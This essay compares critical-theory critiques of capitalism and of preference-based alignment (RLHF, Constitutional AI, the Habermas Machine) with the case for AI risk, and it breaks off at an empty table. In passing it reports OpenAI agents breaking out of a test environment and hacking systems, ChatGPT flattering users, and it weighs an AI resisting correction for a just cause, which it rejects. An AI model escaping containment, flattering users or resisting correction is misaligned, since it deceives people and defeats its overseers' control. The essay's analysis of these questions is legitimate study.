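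Both readings could be correct. The economist Bruce Yandle noticed that Baptists and bootleggers both supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists on principle and the bootleggers because the bans helped their business. Amodei may likewise support his plan on principle even though his company would profit from it. If so, the plan might still be good policy, just as a fire code can save lives and also make money for sprinkler manufacturers.

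The details of a law would help to tell the readings apart. If it applies only to the largest systems and exempts small developers, it will do little to keep out new rivals. If companies choose their own evaluators and keep the results secret, they will have captured it, whatever they intended. Lobbying records would also help, by showing whether companies support the same provisions in closed meetings as in published essays, and whether they still support a bill after legislators add something they dislike, such as liability for damage. OpenAI's lobbying in Europe, the obvious precedent, supports the sceptics' reading.

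An AI company leader who sincerely fears catastrophe should want a slowdown whether the company is behind or ahead. If the leader's support for pacing AI changes with the company's competitive position, capture is the better explanation than sincere fear.

One test of whether talk of extinction is a distraction is how companies treat other laws. Crary says that people who fear extinction often combine that fear with efforts to block regulation of anything else. A company that asks for catastrophe laws while opposing rules on privacy, labour and discrimination would support her claim. A company that accepted both would be much harder to accuse of using future harm to hide present harm. Legislators could find out which kind of company they face by putting both sets of rules in the same bill.

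## Does capitalism already behave like the misaligned AI that people fear?

Several critics of the technology industry think that companies already behave like the machine in the paperclip story. They say a company pursues only money, and the people who work for it or live near it matter only as far as they affect how much it makes. If the likeness is real, it could mean that talk of rogue AI is a confused way of talking about capitalism. It could also support the opposite conclusion, that societies which already struggle to restrain companies are about to let them build something harder to restrain.

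### Capital as an automatic subject

The idea is much older than AI. In the first volume of *Capital* (1867), Marx compares two ways of using money. A weaver sells linen and spends the money on a Bible, which is what he wanted, so the exchange is over. A merchant buys cotton for £100 and sells it for £110. He starts and ends with money, so the only point of the exchange is to have more of it, and he has no natural place to stop because he can use the £110 to start another round just as he used the £100.

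Marx called value an "automatic subject" when it circulates from money into goods and back again, because it seems to change form and grow by itself. The capitalist supplies the conscious intention, and he counts as a capitalist only so far as he makes the endless increase of money his own aim.

On this account, capital resembles Bostrom's machine in that its goal has no upper limit and everything else is a means to it. But Bostrom's machine is an agent with a plan, while nobody plans the growth of capital as a whole. It happens because millions of people each need to sell something.

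Hegel described history as the work of a spirit that develops by its own logic, and Lukács gave that role to the working class. In *Time, Labor, and Social Domination* (1993), the historian Moishe Postone argued that Marx had given it to capital, as a criticism. On Postone's reading, the basic form of domination under capitalism is impersonal. People are subject to pressures that they create by working and trading, and factory owners can't escape them either.

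Postone compares the pressure to a treadmill. Suppose weavers produce 20 yards of cloth an hour, and one firm buys a loom that produces 40. While its rivals still use old looms, the firm can sell at nearly the old price and earn almost twice as much per hour. Once every firm has the new loom, the price falls by about half and an hour of weaving earns what it did before. Society benefits from having twice as much cloth, but every firm now has to work at the new speed to stay in business.

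This gives the critique of instrumental reason a mechanism that Horkheimer and Adorno never clearly supplied. Firms on the treadmill must treat materials and people as means to output or close. But the Soviet Union abolished private ownership of industry, and its planners still diverted rivers to grow cotton, which caused the Aral Sea to begin drying up. Postone held that the Soviet state had never really abolished capital, because it still organised society around labour and growth. That may be right, but it leaves very few societies to test the theory against.

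### Corporations as slow AI

The science fiction writer Charles Stross reached a similar view without Marx's theory of value. In *Dude, you broke the future!*, a talk to a hackers' congress in Leipzig, Stross (2018) calls corporations "very old, very slow AIs". They are artificial, the law treats them as persons, and they pursue goals. Whether they sell beer or life insurance, they need revenue to avoid going bust or being bought by a bigger company. His main example is the car industry, together with the oil, road-building and insurance businesses around it. About 1.25 million people die on the roads each year as a side effect of selling cars.

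Stross calls the search for revenue a case of instrumental convergence, which describes companies better than his other term, "paperclip maximizer". A company that needs money to make batteries is like Bostrom's agent gathering resources for some further goal. Marx made the stronger claim that money is the goal and the product is a means to it. Real firms fall between these two descriptions. A baker who closes on Sundays to see her children is not maximising profit, but a listed company whose shareholders will replace a manager for missing a profit target comes much closer to doing so.

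Ted Chiang, another science fiction writer, published a similar essay in the same month as Stross's talk. Chiang (2017), in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, begins with Elon Musk's example of an AI that is told to pick strawberries and ends up covering the Earth in strawberry fields. Chiang thinks such a machine lacks insight, the ability to step back and ask whether what one is doing is a good idea. He found this odd in something supposedly so clever until he realised that corporations lack insight too, and that we are surrounded by them. The people in charge may have it, but capitalism doesn't reward them for using it. He concludes that technology billionaires have "unconsciously created a devil in their own image". Cory Doctorow, writing for Boing Boing (2017), agrees that the billionaires are projecting onto computers a fear of the businesses they "nominally command".

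Chiang does not claim that warnings about AI are a deliberate ploy to distract the public. He points out that Mark Zuckerberg was relaxed about AI, even though he had an obvious motive to draw attention away from Facebook.

Scott Alexander replied to Chiang in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (Slate Star Codex, 2018). He accepts that corporations resemble misaligned AI. The people who make up Facebook know that people value seeing their friends offline, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge, and a future machine could well understand what people value and have no incentive to act on it either. He denies that this resemblance makes the machine less dangerous. A fusion power plant would resemble a star, he argues, but nobody concludes that stars are the real power plants and that we will never build one. He adds that Bostrom and Yudkowsky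 were writing about the danger before Silicon Valley took an interest, so the fear did not start with billionaires.

Alexander is right about this, and Chiang's own comparison supports him. If corporations can be powerful without insight, then power doesn't require insight, and the strawberry machine is less absurd than Chiang makes it sound. Stross's reassurance is also out of date. In 2017 he saw little evidence that self-directed AI was coming "any time now", but less than nine years later OpenAI's agents were breaking out of a test environment.

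Chiang has a better point about people who hope to make AI "friendly". He finds the hope ironic, because society did nothing to align the goals of Facebook or Amazon with the public good. Aligning those companies proved difficult even though legislators could tax them and courts could fine them, which is a reason to worry more about AI. His remedy is for companies to develop insight, "not to abandon capitalism completely". But he says himself that capitalism doesn't reward insight, and a manager who sees the danger and slows down may lose to one who doesn't.

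### Two companies and a trap

Alexander had written about that problem in "Meditations on Moloch" (2014). The title refers to Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*, in which Moloch, an ancient god of child sacrifice, stands for industrial civilisation. Alexander uses the name for any competition in which people must give up something they value to keep up, and which no one can escape by acting alone. A garment manufacturer might like to pay his workers more, but he can't if cheaper rivals would then drive him out of business. Alexander also gives examples outside capitalism, such as arms races, or an island of rats that stop making art because rats that only look for food leave more offspring.

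Suppose two AI companies, A and B, can each be careful or fast. A careful company tests each system thoroughly before training the next. The numbers stand for how well each company does, with A's first.

| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A is fast** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful and 4 by being fast, because being fast lets it take most of the market. If B is fast, A gets 0 by being careful and 1 by being fast. A therefore does better by being fast whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both are fast and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by being careful.

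Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It arises even if both companies are right about the danger, and a chief executive with the insight Chiang wants would face the same incentives. Promising each other to be careful doesn't help, because each company does better by breaking the promise.

The blog Nintil objects that Alexander assumes people are completely selfish, and suggests that niceness would win if they were only 95 per cent selfish. That would not be enough in this game. Suppose each company adds a fraction *w* of its rival's payoff to its own. If the rival is careful, A values being careful at 3 + 3*w* and being fast at 4. If the rival is fast, the values are 4*w* and 1 + *w*. In both cases A chooses to be careful only if *w* is more than one third, but at 95 per cent selfishness *w* is only one twentieth.

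Repeating the game makes more difference. If each company stays careful until the other cheats and then goes fast in every later round, a company that cheats gets 4 once and 1 in each round after that. If it stays careful, it gets 3 every round. Staying careful is the better choice as long as the company values each round at least a third as much as the one before. But a company that expects the winner of this round to take everything has no later payoffs to lose by cheating, and people who believe in an intelligence explosion expect something like that.

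A law is simpler. If the government fines each company 2 for going fast, going fast is worth 2 against a careful rival and −1 against a fast one. Being careful is then the better choice whatever the rival does, even if no one becomes kinder.

### Who set the payoffs?

Alexander and the Marxists agree that people can do terrible things because of their position, without being especially greedy. Alexander credits Marx with understanding this very well. He and the Marxists disagree about how to treat the table.

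A game theorist takes the 4 and the 0 as given, while a critical theorist asks why a careful company gets nothing. Part of the answer is law. As Stross recounts, the British Parliament let people register companies for a fee in 1844, and later limited what shareholders could lose if a company failed. Shareholders in a company that causes a disaster can therefore lose their investment but usually nothing more. They also choose the directors, while the people who have to live with the product do not. Legislators made these rules and could change them, so treating the payoffs as facts of nature is reification. The table also leaves out the public, so a catastrophe that killed a million bystanders would not change any of its numbers unless somebody made the companies pay.

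James O'Sullivan's essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, published in the magazine Noema in December 2025, describes a "race to the bottom of responsibility" in which every company excuses its own speed by pointing to a less careful rival. He argues that public policy lets private investors keep the profits if the promised breakthroughs arrive, but leaves the public with much of the cost of power-hungry data centres if they don't.

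O'Sullivan's best example is Sam Altman's dismissal from OpenAI in November 2023. A non-profit board controlled the company, supposedly so that its mission would come before profit. The board dismissed Altman because it doubted his candour. Employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion, offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. Altman soon returned, and most of the board left. This is what one would expect if capital overrules the people nominally in charge of it. The test is imperfect, though, because the dispute was more about honesty than the speed of development, and many employees may have preferred Altman to the board.

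O'Sullivan also calls the companies' fear of less careful rivals a "paranoid logic", but given the game's payoffs, a company that expects to lose ground by slowing down is right. He is more convincing when he denies that the race is inevitable. He wants citizens' assemblies with real authority, public ownership of key computing resources, and a duty to demonstrate safety before deployment. That duty would directly change what a company gains by being fast.

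Alexander could accept much of this. He compares incentives to a landscape that determines where rivers run, and says people can dig canals. But he worries that they dig only when they have an incentive to, so legislators who depend on donations may be trapped too. Property relations also can't explain every trap. The United States and the Soviet Union had opposite property systems, yet each built tens of thousands of nuclear warheads. A country that put its AI companies under democratic control would still have to deal with other countries that had not.

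Alexander and critical theorists disagree more sharply about the remedy. Alexander thinks that any community that opts out of the competition will eventually lose to outsiders, so he hopes for a superintelligent "Gardener" that shares human values and is strong enough to suppress every rival permanently. That would end the competition, but critical theorists would call it permanent domination. They would prefer to change the incentives by agreement, though to answer Alexander they would have to show that enough people and governments can agree in time.

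### What one company can do alone

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally. A small test of this claim came soon after, on 30 November 2026, when Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its security and alignment. Pretraining is the stage in which a model first learns from enormous amounts of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling the delay "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

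The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated a much smaller effect on the wider world. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that in the group's model the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks that figure is slightly too low.

This fits the idea of a trap, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The effect is small partly because Anthropic delayed only one stage of its work and continued the rest of its research. We can't infer from the estimate what would happen if a leading company stopped altogether. Lifland expects a larger effect from another of Anthropic's commitments, a 14-day wait before it uses each new model for research on better ones. He estimates that if the wait stayed in force throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research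 by about two weeks.

The proposed law would not gain much time either. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found a delay of only about four months, because researchers would keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped that pacing might gain "an extra year or two". Lifland thinks safety requires many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and therefore probably an international agreement.

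Slowing down may cost less than the table implies. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading after the announcement, which suggests that investors don't always punish caution. But one morning's trading is weak evidence, and investors may have thought the delay would cost Anthropic little. A reader of StanislavKrym's post suspected the same, asking whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have been busy with later stages anyway.

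Amodei accepts that commercial competition can drive a race to the bottom, but he believes a company can also start a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. In the game, skilled people who prefer a careful employer raise the payoff for being careful. He is an interested party, but the mechanism is plausible as long as companies compete for skilled people.

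### Where the likeness breaks down

Companies change slowly, but courts respond even more slowly. Stross notes that Uber had been operating for eight years when the European Court of Justice ruled that it was a taxi service. He expects the law to have even more trouble keeping up with true AIs, which could change faster than any human institution can respond.

Law does constrain companies, though, because they have directors, bank accounts and a registered address, and a court can fine them or break them up. Stross credits regulation with getting seat belts and crumple zones into cars. An AI system that had copied itself onto computers in a dozen countries would be much harder to serve with a court order.

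Companies also depend on people. Workers can refuse instructions, go on strike or give documents to journalists, which the parts of a paperclip maximiser would not do. Stross adds that companies have several aims at once, including whatever their current boss wants. Companies also tend to be short-lived. By his figures, the typical lifespan of a company in the S&P 500 index of large American firms has fallen from 60 years in the 1950s to less than 20 today. Postone could reply that capital outlives every firm, as a species outlives its members, but capital as a whole has no plan that it could defend against people who wanted to change it.

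Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, takes the comparison further. In a talk reported in the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025), he says that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years in the form of collective systems. If so, the word covers much of human civilisation and is of little use for describing a new danger.

Most of these differences make companies less dangerous than the machine Bostrom describes. Someone who argues that AI is nothing new because we already live with corporations has to assume that these differences don't matter. But companies are slow, answerable to courts and made of people partly because machines have not been able to do their work.

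### When institutions stop needing people

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and states have served people partly because they depended on them. Employers needed workers and customers, and governments needed taxpayers and soldiers, so even a selfish ruler had some reason to keep the population fed, educated and reasonably content. AI that does the same work more cheaply removes this reason one task at a time.

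This can happen without any machine rebelling. A company replaces its accountants with AI, a ministry replaces its clerks, and each decision looks sensible to the people who make it. As people lose wages, they also lose the bargaining power they would need to reverse the change. The effects spread between institutions, because a government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has more reason to listen to those companies and less to listen to citizens. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in a permanent loss of human influence, which would be an existential catastrophe.

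Their conclusion belongs to the techno-rationalist account, but a critical theorist would recognise nearly every step of the argument. The argument also doesn't depend on much of the usual case for AI risk. Each system could do exactly what its owner asked, so solving alignment in the narrow sense would not prevent the outcome.

Oil states are a rough precedent. Governments funded by oil revenue instead of taxes are often less answerable to their citizens. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that rights people win while institutions need them can survive after institutions stop needing those people. Pensioners also keep their votes long after they stop working. It is less clear how long such rights would last if the police and the army no longer needed people either.

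Marx would have doubted that capital could do without workers. On his theory only human labour creates value, so a fully automated economy would create none of the value that capital exists to increase. Postone thought this was capitalism's central contradiction, since production needs less and less labour while society still measures wealth by it. He hoped that people could use this contradiction to free themselves from the treadmill. Kulveit and colleagues see no such limit, because companies run by machines could go on trading with one another. Even if Marx was right and full automation ended capitalism, whoever controlled the machines would have no obvious need to share what the machines produced.

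Amodei's race to the top faces the same problem. It relies on recruits who can choose between employers, and Anthropic and its rivals are automating the research those recruits do.

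## Does aligning AI with human preferences entrench domination?

Kulveit and colleagues warned that people could lose their influence even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. AI companies try to serve people besides the owner by showing people pairs of answers, recording which one each person prefers, and adjusting the system until it gives the preferred kind. A critical theorist would ask whom the companies consult and what happens to the people who are outvoted. She would also doubt whether preferences formed in an unjust society are a good guide to improving it.

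### From a rater's choice to a trained system

Engineers call the method reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes it in three steps. First, people called raters compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one.

Next, engineers fit a reward model, a separate program that gives every answer a score, *r*. They look for the scores that best predict the raters' choices under this formula:

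P(A preferred to B) = σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>)

The function σ turns the gap between two scores into a probability. A gap of zero means raters are evenly split, and a large gap means nearly all of them prefer the same answer.

Finally, engineers tune the system to give answers with high scores. A system tuned for nothing else might drift into strange text that the reward model happens to overrate, so they subtract a penalty for moving away from its starting behaviour. Training then pushes the system towards the highest value of:

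average score − β × (distance from starting behaviour)

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. The larger β is, the closer the system stays to how it began, even when changing more would raise its score.

Suppose the question is whether a city should spend spare money on parks or on police, and 60 per cent of raters prefer the answer favouring parks. The gap between the two answers' scores must then be ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5. The best trade-off between score and penalty multiplies the system's starting odds of recommending parks by e<sup>(ln 1.5)/β</sup>, or 1.5<sup>1/β</sup>. If the system started with even odds, β = 1 gives odds of 1.5 to 1, so it recommends parks 60 per cent of the time, matching the share of raters who prefer that answer. With β = 0.1, the odds are 1.5<sup>10</sup>, or about 58 to 1, so it recommends parks about 98 per cent of the time.

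| Raters who prefer A | System gives A at β = 1 | at β = 0.1 | at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.9999% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

Slocum and colleagues report that engineers usually set the penalty weight, β, between 0.01 and 0.1. At the lower end, when raters are almost evenly split between two answers, the model almost always gives the one slightly more of them preferred. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes the optimal system without a penalty as one that always picks the top-scoring answer.

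The starting odds matter too. If the untuned system had favoured police 99 times in 100, then at β = 0.1 it would end up recommending parks only 37 per cent of the time, although most raters wanted parks. The text a model learned from before anyone rated its answers can therefore outweigh the raters' preferences. Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme case preference collapse and warn that it would "completely let the LLM discard minority opinions".

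These figures describe an ideal end point that real training only approaches, but there are signs of the effect in practice. When Slocum and colleagues tuned a small open model in a standard way and asked it for stories about a doctor and a close relative, it kept naming the doctor Amelia. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) cites a finding that models tuned with RLHF can express only a limited range of political views.

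Engineers can fairly defend leaning towards the majority. Raters disagree 37 per cent of the time in one widely used set of comparisons, and researchers think much of this is random error. If a minority rating is simply a mistake, there is no reason to preserve it. The parks example also leaves out a third kind of answer, which sets out the case for each side. If raters like that answer best, training will favour it as strongly as it would have favoured the majority's view, and the answer will still include the minority's.

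Slocum and colleagues also propose a fix, which splits the penalty into one part that rewards variety and another that keeps the system near its starting behaviour. At one setting, if the system starts out equally likely to give either of two answers, a 60–40 split among raters produces a 60–40 split in its answers. They got the best results between that setting and the usual one, because quality fell when they pushed variety too far. Engineers can therefore protect minority views, but with some loss of quality. The penalty's weight, β, is a good example of what Feenberg called a technical code, since it helps determine how much a minority counts but looks like an ordinary engineering setting.

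### Preferences that people learned from an unjust society

Marcuse would have distrusted the raters' preferences even if they had been unanimous, because he thought that a society could give people false needs. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) raises a similar worry from within alignment research. It criticises the usual approach, which it calls "preferentist", for assuming that preferences represent people's values well enough, that rational agents maximise the satisfaction of their preferences, and that a safe AI system should do the same on people's behalf. One of its objections, drawn from the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, is that people adapt their preferences to what is available to them.

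A woman who has never met a female engineer might ask an AI assistant for career advice and say she would like something part-time near home. An assistant that matches her preferences will find her such a job, and she will probably rate the assistant highly. But its help will not change the conditions that led her to ask for so little.

The usual fix is to align AI with what a person would want if she knew more. This works if she hasn't heard that a local college offers an engineering course. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that it doesn't work when an oppressive or addictive environment has changed what she wants, because the change didn't come from learning facts, and learning more may not undo it.

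*The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) describes a more ambitious version, Eliezer Yudkowsky's suggestion that AI be aligned with what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and had become the people they wished to be. This is close to the view of Marcuse, who trusted people's own account of their needs only once they were free. Nobody can consult these wiser or freer people, so somebody has to decide what they would say. Marcuse in practice left that decision to the theorist, and Yudkowsky's proposal would leave it to whoever designs the machine.

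The objection is therefore risky for the critics who make it, because a company that overrode its users' wishes by calling them false needs would have more power over them than one that did as they asked. The assistant could instead mention the engineering course and leave the choice to her. This wouldn't need a theory of false needs, but it would need a standard other than her approval, since she might give a lower rating to advice she hadn't asked for.

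Preferences can also go out of date. Gallup found that 4 per cent of Americans approved of marriage between Black and white people in 1958, and 94 per cent in 2021. If raters in 1958 had split 96 to 4 against approval, an assistant that started at even odds and was tuned at β = 0.1 would have defended such marriages in fewer than one answer in ten trillion.

*Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi et al., 2024) says that aligning AI to current values "would risk reifying those values" and could stall social progress. "Reifying" is also the critical theorists' word for this danger. Yoshua Bengio, a co-author, also fears that AI could escape human control, so a person can evidently hold both concerns. Companies retrain their models often, so an assistant would have followed American opinion as it moved. But opinion moved partly because people kept hearing from a minority, and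 it might have moved more slowly if everyone had been consulting an assistant that almost never repeated its views.

Johnson and colleagues would rather train machines in good habits of reasoning, such as admitting ignorance and looking for other points of view, and leave institutions to decide how values should change. One habit they suggest is a bias towards inaction when an action would be harmful by any of several conflicting norms. That could favour the existing order as much as preference training does. A strike harms somebody by some norm, so an assistant with this bias might decline to help organise one, which would in effect side with the employer. Johnson and colleagues add that a machine would have to learn when the habit applies, which is the difficult part.

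### What a score leaves out

A reward model is a literal case of what Adorno called identity thinking, the habit of mistaking a measure of a thing for the whole thing. It is trained on which answers raters choose, but not on their reasons. One rater may pick an answer because it is honest and another because it is short, but both choices raise the same score.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain the loss by separating thin concepts from thick ones. A thin concept such as "better" only ranks things, while thick concepts such as "honest", "funny" and "healthy" describe a thing as well as judging it. If we know only that a person preferred one answer, we can't easily predict what she would want in a new situation, but we can make a good guess if we also know that she valued its honesty.

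People also cannot always rank their options. In one of their examples, a person must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may be unable to call either option better and still deny that they are equally good. A slightly lower rent would decide between two equally good flats, but a slightly higher salary abroad would not decide her choice. Raters who have to choose between such options will split more or less at random, and the reward model will then score the options as equal.

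Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a single score works well enough for groceries, travel plans or maths homework, where people readily trade one value against another. They see a problem when a company uses scores from such narrow judgements to shape an assistant that advises people about everything. They suggest that AI systems could model each value separately, combine values only where people do, and leave some options unranked.

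Adorno could answer that several numbers leave things out just as one does. But he accepted that all thinking uses concepts, and an assistant that can tell the would-be emigrant that her options have no common scale is still better than one that must rank them. Engineers could add that an assistant replies in sentences rather than scores, so even a system trained on single numbers can describe her dilemma well if raters rewarded such descriptions. The score limits what training can correct, which is a smaller fault than limiting everything the system can express.

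### Who chooses the raters?

When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, it hired about 40 contractors to rate and write answers. They agreed roughly 73 per cent of the time. OpenAI selected them, wrote their instructions and chose β. Hundreds of millions of people now use assistants trained in broadly this way, and hardly any could say what the raters' instructions were, let alone change them. By the critical theorists' definition, this is a fairly clear case of domination, although a mild one for a user who can switch to another company's product. The raters are in a weaker position because they apply rules they had no part in making, as did the Kenyan data workers who labelled text for ChatGPT.

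Gabriel and Ghazavi make much the same complaint in more measured language. They observe that researchers have mostly studied how to align one machine with one person. They want "social value alignment", in which AI systems follow principles widely endorsed by the people they affect. They also quote the AI researcher Shakir Mohamed, who wrote of his own profession that "we rely on inherited thinking and sets of unquestioned values".

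Gabriel and Ghazavi describe an experiment that suggests consulting more people is a limited remedy. The Moral Machine, an online study, asked millions of people whose lives a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. In some poorer countries, people tended to put more weight on the lives of those with higher status. If a company trained its cars on those answers, the cars would favor higher-status people even though the company had consulted the public widely.

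The critics' objections are in tension. If the problem is that AI's owners make the decisions, then ordinary people should make them instead. But if injustice has shaped what ordinary people prefer, their votes will reproduce it. Habermas's answer is to have people settle norms by giving one another reasons, since people sometimes drop a preference when they have to defend it to the person it harms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also favour negotiation. They propose that AI systems follow standards suited to their social roles, as doctors and teachers do, and that everyone with a stake in a role help negotiate its standards. They say much less about who would organise the negotiation, or what would happen if a company refused to take part.

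### The Habermas Machine

In October 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, reported in *Science* on an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine. They tested it in Britain on political questions, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Participants, usually in groups of about five, each wrote an opinion privately. A language model then drafted several statements that the whole group might accept. A reward model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and the system used these rankings to choose a winner in a simulated election. Members criticised the winning statement, the machine revised it through the same process, and the members voted on the results.

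The 5,734 participants across the experiments preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and outside judges rated the machine's clearer, more informative and fairer. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points after the discussion. The revised statements incorporated dissenters' criticisms while still respecting the majority. Tessler and colleagues found similar results in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British public.

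The Habermas Machine uses preference training, yet it did not erase the minority's views, as happened in the parks example. Ordinary RLHF merges all the raters' preferences into one score, whereas Tessler and colleagues predicted each person's ranking separately and combined the rankings by a voting rule. They also let the losers object and then tried again. Much of the damage in the parks example therefore comes from how engineers combine preferences, which they can change without giving up preference training.

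Habermas might still have objected to the use of his name. In communicative action, people try to convince one another and must answer one another's objections. Participants in the Habermas Machine study instead wrote to a machine, which looked for wording they would endorse. A system trained to win approval can learn to please people instead of informing them. OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT in April 2025 because it flattered users, and later explained that it had given extra weight to their thumbs-up ratings. An AI mediator could similarly win votes with a statement too vague for anyone to oppose.

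The outside judges' clarity ratings suggest that the machine's drafts were not vague. Its role was not hidden, and anyone could reject its drafts. It seems fairer to compare it to a good secretary than to a participant in the debate, because a secretary need not believe a motion to draft it, as long as the members can argue over it and vote it down. Tessler and colleagues would have learned more about agreement in Habermas's sense if they had also tested whether participants could explain their opponents' reasons afterwards, and whether they still agreed a month later.

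Some disputes also have no common ground worth finding. If a landlord wants to evict a tenant and the tenant wants to stay, a statement that both can sign may reflect how badly the tenant needs to settle. Habermas's standard requires that nobody agree under pressure, and a mediator cannot remove that pressure by rewording the statement.

### From raters to written rules

Companies now rely less on raters than they did in 2022. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that it had taught its R1 model to reason largely by rewarding correct answers to maths and coding problems, which a program can check. Other companies train in a similar way. A proof's validity does not depend on a rater's opinion, so the critique of preferences does not apply to that part of training.

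But DeepSeek still used preference-based reward models to make R1 helpful and harmless. *Diverse Preference Optimization* calls RLHF "a crucial component" of training models to match human preferences, and *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* covers newer methods that skip the separate reward model but still learn from comparisons. Preferences have therefore become less important mainly for tasks with a right answer to check. They still guide how an assistant handles moral and political questions, the behaviour that concerns critical theorists most.

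In many cases another AI system now makes the comparisons. In Anthropic's method, Constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises its own answers using written principles, and engineers train it on the revisions. They can then have a model choose between pairs of answers using the same principles, replacing the human rater without changing the formula. This makes the method easier to criticise, because anyone can read a published list of principles and object to particular ones, which isn't possible with the unwritten preferences of 40 contractors.

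Microsoft published a draft of such a document, Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, in September 2026. The 37-page draft should guide the company's models from 2027, according to Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026). BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) reports that Microsoft's AI would never resist correction or shutdown, would communicate in ways people can understand, and would treat any breach of the code as a failure, even if the AI completed the task. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, cited the July 2026 hack by OpenAI's agents, about 700 by his count, as "a warning shot".

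Microsoft's draft differs from Anthropic's constitution on the status of AI models. Anthropic describes itself as "deeply uncertain" whether its model Claude could be sentient or have moral status. Microsoft states that its AI is "not conscious" and rejects the idea that models might have rights. Philosophers have not settled the question, but Microsoft proposes to train its models on one answer. If the models then tell users that they are not conscious, those statements will be evidence of little beyond how Microsoft trained them.

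### Whose control is "human control"?

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) defines loss of control as the point at which a model can no longer be "reliably directed, modified, or shut down". The definition doesn't specify who directs the model. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Microsoft AI says it hopes to "keep humanity in control" and announces that it has formed an in-house team to work on this. In practice, only Microsoft's staff and, within limits, its customers can modify or shut down a Microsoft model. This is "human control" in the sense that no machine is in charge, but most people have no control over the model.

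People who fear a runaway optimiser have good reason to care mainly about the first sense, because if nobody can switch a machine off, it hardly matters who has the authority to do so. Critical theorists care about the second, and better alignment could make their problem worse, because an owner with a perfectly obedient system no longer needs staff who might refuse an order or expose it.

An AI system can accept shutdown without obeying every order. It could refuse to help the police identify peaceful protesters and still let its owner switch it off. But if it also never resists correction, its owner can retrain it until it stops refusing. Even so, AI should not resist correction in a good cause, because nobody can yet reliably tell a machine that resists for the sake of justice from one that is protecting a bad goal. Both would give the same justification. It is safer to leave the machine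 correctable and limit its owner through courts, regulators and employees who can see what the company has instructed it to do.

Microsoft invited the public to comment on its draft for six weeks. Suleyman mentioned open questions such as how AI should treat somebody in a sensitive state. These are worth asking, but his examples did not include whether Microsoft should build superintelligence at all, and the company decides what to do with the replies. An American government agency that proposes a regulation must generally respond to significant comments, and a court can strike down the regulation if the agency doesn't. A company that consults the public about its AI has no such duty.

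In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on them. The public's list overlapped with Anthropic's by about half. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the public's version and later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution.

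## Do the critics answer the case for AI risk or talk past it?

Someone who fears that AI could kill everyone might accept that companies should consult the public about it, that an unjust society shapes what raters prefer, and that AI executives profit from their own warnings. None of this would make them less afraid. To refute the argument for AI risk, a critic has to show that at least one of its five premises is false or badly supported.

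Some critics deny a premise of the case for AI risk. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that nobody has given a good reason to expect AI systems to seek power on a catastrophic scale. Other critics extend the worry to institutions, as Ted Chiang did when he compared companies to a machine that covers the Earth in strawberry fields. Others distrust the people making the case, as Gebru and Torres do when they trace the pursuit of AGI to eugenics. Some reject the way the question is framed. A follower of Habermas, for example, might refuse to discuss how likely a catastrophe is until somebody explains who agreed to take the risk.

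If a critic refutes a premise, the argument fails. Even if the other objections succeed completely, all five premises can still be true, though these objections may change what people ought to do about the danger.

| Premise | Who denies it | Who leaves it standing | What critics ask instead |
|---|---|---|---|
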